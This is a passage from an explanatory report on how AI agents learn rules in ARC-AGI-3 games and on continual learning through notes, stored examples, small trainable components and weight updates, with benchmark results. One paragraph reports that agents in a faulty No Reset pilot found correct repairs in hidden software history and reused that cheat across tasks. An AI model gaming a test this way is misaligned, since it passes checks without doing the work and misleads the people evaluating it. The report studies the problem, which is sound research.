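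The games are also easier to learn from. *Memento 3* (2026) treats them as deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. A single observation then eliminates every rule that predicted something else, without changing the relative probabilities of the rest. An agent that starts with eight equally likely rules can find the right one in three tests if each test eliminates half of those remaining. Noisy results are far less informative. If a supplier delivers on time 70% of the time, a buying agent needs about 36 orders on average to find that rate 20 times as likely as a rate of 50%.

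A lack of noise isn't enough, however. The models that scored below 1% in March played the same deterministic games. Three older models in the protein study kept repeating measurements even after Karim and Keon told them the results were exact.

Longer reasoning helps mainly when the harness discards earlier reasoning. In the standard harness, which does this, ARC Prize measured 38.6% for GPT-6 Astra at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. The maximum-effort run was also cheaper, at about $26,000 compared with $48,000, because the model needed fewer actions. In the provider adapter, which preserves the model's history, the score was at least 98.4% at every level from medium upwards, and Constantin gives 96.7% for no reasoning at all. A model that keeps its history apparently has little need to think at length before each move. The result without reasoning also suggests that much of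 the benefit comes from the preserved record of play, since there should be little private reasoning to preserve in that run.

The games also make it obvious when an agent has more to learn, because an agent that doesn't understand a level can't finish it. An agent playing a mediocre slot machine, by contrast, keeps receiving payoffs and may never find out that another machine pays more. *GameRecreationBench* lets agents decide when they have seen enough. In 691 of 700 runs, the agent declared its copy of the game finished while most of the original was still unplayed. Even GPT-6 Astra explores too little when it can move on without learning more. It earned 81% of the points for rules that showed up in ordinary play, but only 60% for rules that apply under special conditions, which agents seldom looked for.

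Finally, the games are grids of coloured cells with no words, so they contain nothing like the misleading names that drew Qwen3 and OLMo to the worst option in a bandit problem.

### What the games leave out

In a noisy environment, an agent has to decide whether a surprising result refutes its rule or was just chance. OPINE-World's method would get this wrong. If a supplier delivered a random half of its orders late, the agent would keep looking for a hidden condition that doesn't exist.

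The games also change only when the agent acts, and the next frame arrives immediately. Some rules depend on what happened earlier, as in the game g50t, so an effect can appear several moves after its cause. But the agent can repeat the same sequence from the same starting point and expect the same result. By contrast, a factory that orders a part on Monday may receive it three weeks later, after it has placed a dozen other orders and the supplier has hired new drivers.

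Mistakes in the games also do little harm. Many games have an undo key, and people in the tests could restart a level whenever they liked. The Foundation counts every action equally, so pressing an unknown key counts as one action whether it moves a block or loses the level. The Foundation argues that an agent that acts less also runs fewer risks, but this scoring gives an agent no special reason to avoid dangerous experiments over merely useless ones. An agent that buys supplies for a factory could stop production by testing an unknown supplier with its most urgent order.

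## Do they keep what they learn after the task ends?

An agent that works out the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game loses them when its session ends. A buying agent that learns in March that a supplier delivers late will have to learn it again in April, unless something outside the session stores the lesson.

In continual learning, an agent gains lasting skills or knowledge from a series of tasks without losing what it learned earlier. The agent can keep a lesson in written notes, in stored examples of past work, in a small trainable component attached to the model, or in the model's own weights.

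### Notes and stored examples

An agent's notes are files that the harness adds to the agent's context in later sessions. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the customer decides where to store them, so a factory can read, correct or delete what its buying agent has recorded. Notes need no training and take effect in the next session, but they use tokens whenever the agent reads them. They are useless if the agent never writes the lesson down or can't find it later, and harmful if the lesson is false.

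*CLIN* (2023) was an early demonstration that an agent can use written notes to carry lessons from one task to another. Its agent attempted simulated science tasks, such as growing a plant, and revised its notes between attempts. With these notes, its score on the first try rose by 4 points in new environments and 13 points on new tasks, while its weights stayed fixed.

An agent can also store whole solutions and search them for a similar case, but these solutions are often too specific to reuse. When the buying agent orders rubber seals in December, its search may not find the record of how it ordered steel bolts the previous December, although the same supplier is again likely to be late before the holidays. *ArcMemo* (2025) therefore stores single abstract ideas instead of whole solutions. On ARC-AGI-1, an older set of grid puzzles, this raised the score from 55.17 without memory to 59.33.

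### A small component that learns

Developers can leave the language model alone and train only a small part that makes the final choice. In Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OLIVIA*, this part chooses which tool the agent uses next. Just before the model would name a tool, the system reads out the model's activations as a list of numbers u, which describes the current situation. It then gives each tool a the score

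score(a) = θₐ · u + α √(uᵀ Aₐ⁻¹ u)

and picks the tool with the highest one. The first term predicts the reward from using the tool in this situation. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, as in the UCB rule, and α sets its size. Aₐ is a table of numbers that summarises the situations in which the agent has already used the tool. If there were only one situation, with u = 1, the bonus would be α after no tries and α/√(1 + n) after n tries.

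After each choice, the system updates θ and A only for the chosen tool. Yu and colleagues start θ from the language model's representation of the tool's name, so the agent has sensible preferences before it gets any feedback. On four sets of tool-use tasks, their system improved faster than a version of CLIN and ended with better results.

Updating the component takes little compute compared with retraining a model. If u has 4,096 numbers, the table for each tool has about 17 million entries, while the model has billions of weights. But the component can learn only which tool to pick from a list, so it couldn't store a new fact, such as a supplier's holidays. In the tests, it also received feedback after every step on whether the chosen tool was one of the correct ones, and a buying agent would rarely get feedback so quickly.

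### Why new training can overwrite old skills

Further training on records of the agent's work puts lessons into the weights, but it can also destroy older skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

This forgetting happens because different skills share the same weights. Suppose a tiny model predicts how many days late a part will be. It adds a weight u if the part comes from abroad and a weight v if it travels by sea. Foreign parts that travel by sea are 2 days late, and the model has learned u = 1 and v = 1. Developers then train it on records of foreign parts that travel by air, which are 3 days late. This raises u to 3 and leaves v unchanged, because v doesn't affect the prediction for air freight. The model is now right about air freight but predicts that sea freight will be 4 days late instead of 2.

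The model could have learned both lessons, since u = 3 and v = −1 fit all the records. Training on the old and new records together would have produced those weights. Mixing in old examples is therefore a common remedy, though each update then takes more computation and developers must keep the old data or a substitute. Developers can also penalise changes to weights that matter for earlier skills, or freeze the original weights and train a small addition. Both methods protect what the model knows by limiting how much it can change, so it may learn new things less well.

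Mistakes are also harder to undo in weights than in notes. Lorica (2026) points out in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* that people can inspect, correct and roll back an external memory more easily than weights. A factory can delete one false note about a supplier, but if it restores an earlier copy of the weights, it also loses everything useful the model has learned since. An update to the weights can also change behaviour that developers tested before release, so they would have to repeat at least some of those tests.

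### Measuring learning apart from ability

An agent can do well on a long series of tasks without learning anything from them, simply because it was good at them to begin with. To measure learning, researchers compare the agent with an identical one whose memory they wipe between tasks. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, express the difference as a share of the possible improvement:

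gain = (r_memory − r_wiped) / (r_max − r_wiped)

Here r_memory and r_wiped are the two agents' average rewards, and r_max is the highest possible reward.

In one of the six tasks, the agent receives 90 scans of a radio band and reports after each one which frequencies belong to a transmitter. Transmitters can be silent for long periods, so an agent that sees only the current scan will miss some of them. GPT-5.4 scored 0.513 out of 1 with its history and 0.220 without it. Its gain was (0.513 − 0.220) / (1 − 0.220), or about 38% of the possible improvement.

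The other tasks are forecasting furniture sales, playing poker, querying a database with obscure column names, working on an unfamiliar codebase and estimating patients' survival from clinical studies. Each has a hidden structure that a model can't have learned in training, such as the habits of a poker opponent. The next table gives the average gain over all six tasks for some of the systems.

| What the agent keeps | Model | Gain | Cost of a full run |
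|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Memories extracted by software (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| A playbook revised after each problem (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| Its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. It did work better than the notes and the playbook, but Mem0 matched it with the same model and at the same cost.

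Results also differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with notes made the best sales forecasts of all the systems. But in poker, its total score was 317 when its memory was wiped after every hand and 115 when it kept notes.

Some agents overreacted to the latest result. In the sales task, one agent decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York and forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. One round later, it decided that it had underestimated demand and forecast growth from 321 to 580 within five years, even though its overall score for 75 forecasts had only fallen from 0.945 to 0.936.

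Memory can help only if earlier tasks contain something useful for later ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds sequences of coding, research and language tasks in which the agent can reuse earlier partial solutions, evidence or procedures, and compares them with ordinary sequences that don't guarantee this. On the ordinary sequences, results barely differed between memory designs, and memory often helped only a little and sometimes made the agent worse. *ContinualSkillBench* gives agents 100 related subtasks of increasing difficulty in each of five domains. Working through them in order generally helped, but how much varied widely by model and domain.

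### Right lessons that go unused

Continual-ARC, a benchmark from November 2026, gives an agent small grid puzzles that return after a pause with new inputs. Because the inputs change, an old answer is useless, but a note of the puzzle's rule should save work. The agent loses one point for each wrong answer or request for a demonstration, and the full 16 points if it fails to solve the puzzle.

*Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) reports results for GPT-6 Luna in three harnesses. One of them, hermes-agent, loaded stored skill files on nearly all of the 175 returns, but this saved almost nothing because the files contained general advice. When the researchers told the agents to keep one runnable program per puzzle, they saved 17% to 62% of the budget that learning could save. So the agents were able to store useful lessons but hadn't chosen to.

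The agent solved the puzzle on 52% of the 46 returns where it received notes naming that puzzle, and on 81% of the other 129 returns. The notes may have misled it, but it may also have written such notes mostly about puzzles it found hard.

Another harness had stored the right rule for every recurring puzzle, but its software showed the model only six memory entries, chosen before the puzzle appeared. Lorica reports that the right rule therefore reached the model only 40 of the 154 times a puzzle returned and the rule was available. A better model or better notes would not have solved this problem, because the fault was in the retrieval.

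An agent can also have a lesson in its notes and fail to apply it. In the clinical task of Continual Learning Bench, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, 28 of which depended on measurements that the current study lacked. Its notes contained relevant evidence from earlier studies, but the agent decided that those 28 groups belonged to a different study and gave them all the same estimates.

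### Wrong lessons that persist

An agent has to decide what to remember before it knows what will come next. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) compares this to Kierkegaard's remark that people live forwards but understand backwards. Anthropic studied how Claude models handle the problem in the video game *Pokémon Red*, where the player explores a large map and wins badges. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes a run in which Claude wrote down the wrong location for a building. Claude trusted the note, kept making the same mistake, and made no progress.

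A process that Anthropic calls dreaming fixed the problem. While the agent is idle, a model rereads the logs of past sessions, corrects the notes and reorganises them. In this case the model compared the note with the log, found the error and rewrote the entry, and Claude then got through that part of the game. This fix requires keeping the original logs, because nothing in the note itself showed that it was false.

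The models also differed in what they wrote down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025, created 413 files in 10,000 steps, many of them about passing details, and won one badge. Claude Fable 5 kept nine files of plans and tested rules (ten by Lorica's count) and won four badges. Claude Opus 5.5 finished the game. Fable 5 is a much stronger model in general than 3.7 Sonnet, so comparing the two doesn't show how much of its progress came from better notes. It would be fairer to compare Fable 5 with a copy of itself that has no memory.

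More direct evidence comes from the database task in Continual Learning Bench, which Anthropic also used. Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled its memory with untested guesses. Claude Opus 5 was the first model to check its rules before saving them, and the later Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 gained a lot from their memory. More explicit instructions about memory can partly make up for a weaker model. In one experiment, they raised an older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641.

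A note that was correct when an agent saved it can later become false. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which the facts changed partway through. After the change, an agent that only ever added notes scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31.

### Sessions that never reset

People often give an agent one task after another in the same session. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) tests how this affects the agent's work. The researchers had agents do up to 40 ordinary tasks in a row, with the conversation and files carried over, and also ran every task in a fresh session for comparison. The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA2 simulates a phone with email, a calendar and contacts, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of real requests to repair or extend software.

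Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well on average in the long sessions as in fresh ones, while DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 5.9 percentage points. All three models wrote 20% to 60% less text per task, partly because they reused scripts and information about the software from earlier tasks. They also became less reliable. GPT-5.4's average success on the software tasks fell by only 0.2 points, but the share of tasks it solved in all three runs fell by 7.6 points.

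Reusing work can carry a mistake into later tasks. In one GAIA2 session, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. It kept using the script for later tasks without checking whether there were more contacts. Across 1,574 runs, agents succeeded 77.2% of the time with scripts that had a fixed limit and 86.7% with scripts that checked for completeness. The limit may not account for the whole difference, because careful agents may also do better for other reasons.

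Agents can also carry over a way to cheat. In a pilot run with a faulty setup, they found the correct repairs in the software's hidden history, and by the third task they were solving everything. The cheat never appeared in fresh sessions, where each reset erased what they had found.

When Froger and colleagues raised the limit on history in the software tasks from 200,000 tokens to a million, all three models did worse in long sessions than they had with the lower limit. With the higher limit, success rates in long sessions were lower than in fresh sessions by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A very small limit also hurt performance on GAIA2, because the agents had to summarise so often that they lost information they needed.

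The researchers then trained Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, in sessions that already contained about 100,000 tokens of earlier work. From there it did six more tasks in a row. The reward for each task except the last also depended on the later ones:

R = 0.85 × own reward + 0.15 × average reward of the later tasks

If a task succeeds with a reward of 1 but the later tasks average 0.4, R is 0.91. An agent that leaves a faulty script behind therefore loses some reward. The table shows the share of SWE-Bench Pro tasks that the model solved after different kinds of training, none of which included software tasks.

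| Training | Fresh sessions | Long sessions |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.8% | 25.6% |
| Single tasks in fresh sessions | 46.3% | 24.4% |
| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% |
| Six tasks in a row after a long history | 48.0% | 42.0% |

Practice with long histories accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Training on six tasks in a row added little accuracy, but the model then used 21% to 41% fewer output tokens than after training on single tasks with a long history. It also tested its work more than twice as often in long sessions as it had before training. The training taught the model to manage its history better, but its weights stayed fixed during the tests, so they didn't store lessons from a user's sessions.

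### Sutton's case for learning without end

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks that an intelligent system should never stop learning. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In a 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he objects to the term "continual learning" because all learning used to be continual. He made much of this case in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, written with David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero.

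Sutton argues that imitating people doesn't give a system a goal, which he regards as a central part of intelligence. A model that predicts what a buyer would write next is matching a text, and whether the part arrives makes no difference to the prediction.

This describes training on text well, but developers now follow it with reinforcement learning. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, a late version of o3 changed its behaviour when its beliefs about the reward changed, as a system with a goal would. Silver and Sutton accept that such training counts as learning from experience, but they are more concerned with where the reward comes from. If people grade an answer before anyone has acted on it, a model can't discover a better answer that the graders would reject. Silver and Sutton would rather use rewards from the world, such as a user's heart rate and sleep for a fitness goal,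 or exam results for someone learning Spanish.

Sutton then argues that without a goal, no outcome is right or wrong, so the system can't learn from what happens. If a part arrives on day 21, an imitator has no goal that would make that a failure.

However, a goal can also come from the prompt. An agent told to get the part within ten days can recognise that day 21 is too late and order differently next time. The agents in Continual Learning Bench improved this way with fixed weights, and the best ARC-AGI-3 players even worked out the goal themselves. The improvement in Continual Learning Bench was modest, though, and the agents got feedback after each problem. An agent that writes market reports may never find out whether they were any good. An agent that kept updating its weights would have the same problem.

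Sutton and Javed's big world hypothesis holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it and has to keep correcting the approximation. On this view, a system that stops learning at release will fall behind. They also call training on synthetic data "a big mistake".

The best reply is that the weights don't have to contain everything. Developers can put general skills into the weights and release new versions, while notes and long contexts supply local facts, such as which supplier is late this month. On this view, a buying agent needs a reliable file on its suppliers more than new weights. Opus 5.5 finished *Pokémon Red* using notes. In a 2025 test of complex searches, Anthropic found that a memory tool, combined with software that clears old material from the context, improved performance by 39%.

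But an agent that reads and writes 50,000 tokens a day fills a million-token context window in 20 days, and the models in Froger and colleagues' study did worse with a window that large than with a smaller one. The agent therefore has to choose what to write in its notes and what to read from them, and most failures with notes happen when it makes these choices. Notes also hold only what the agent can put into words. An experienced buyer may sense from a supplier's emails that a delivery is in trouble without being able to state a rule for it.

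Some evidence suggests that a model can learn things through changes to its weights that it doesn't learn from notes. Lorica reports an experiment in which researchers trained a model with 9 billion weights. With two users sharing the model, its success rate on puzzles it had never seen rose from about 18% to 62%. Part of the gain came from learning to use the agent software. A stronger model also guided the training, so this was not the independent learning from experience that Sutton wants.

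Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm he and colleagues published in 2024. It regularly resets a small share of the least useful units in a network. They designed it to address a different problem, in which a network that trains for a long time gradually loses its ability to learn anything new. Resetting those units doesn't by itself stop new training from changing the weights that old skills depend on.

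Oak Lab aims to build a system with a trillion weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts. Continual Learning Bench could show whether such a system learns more than an agent that keeps notes, but its first round of tests included no system that updates its weights.
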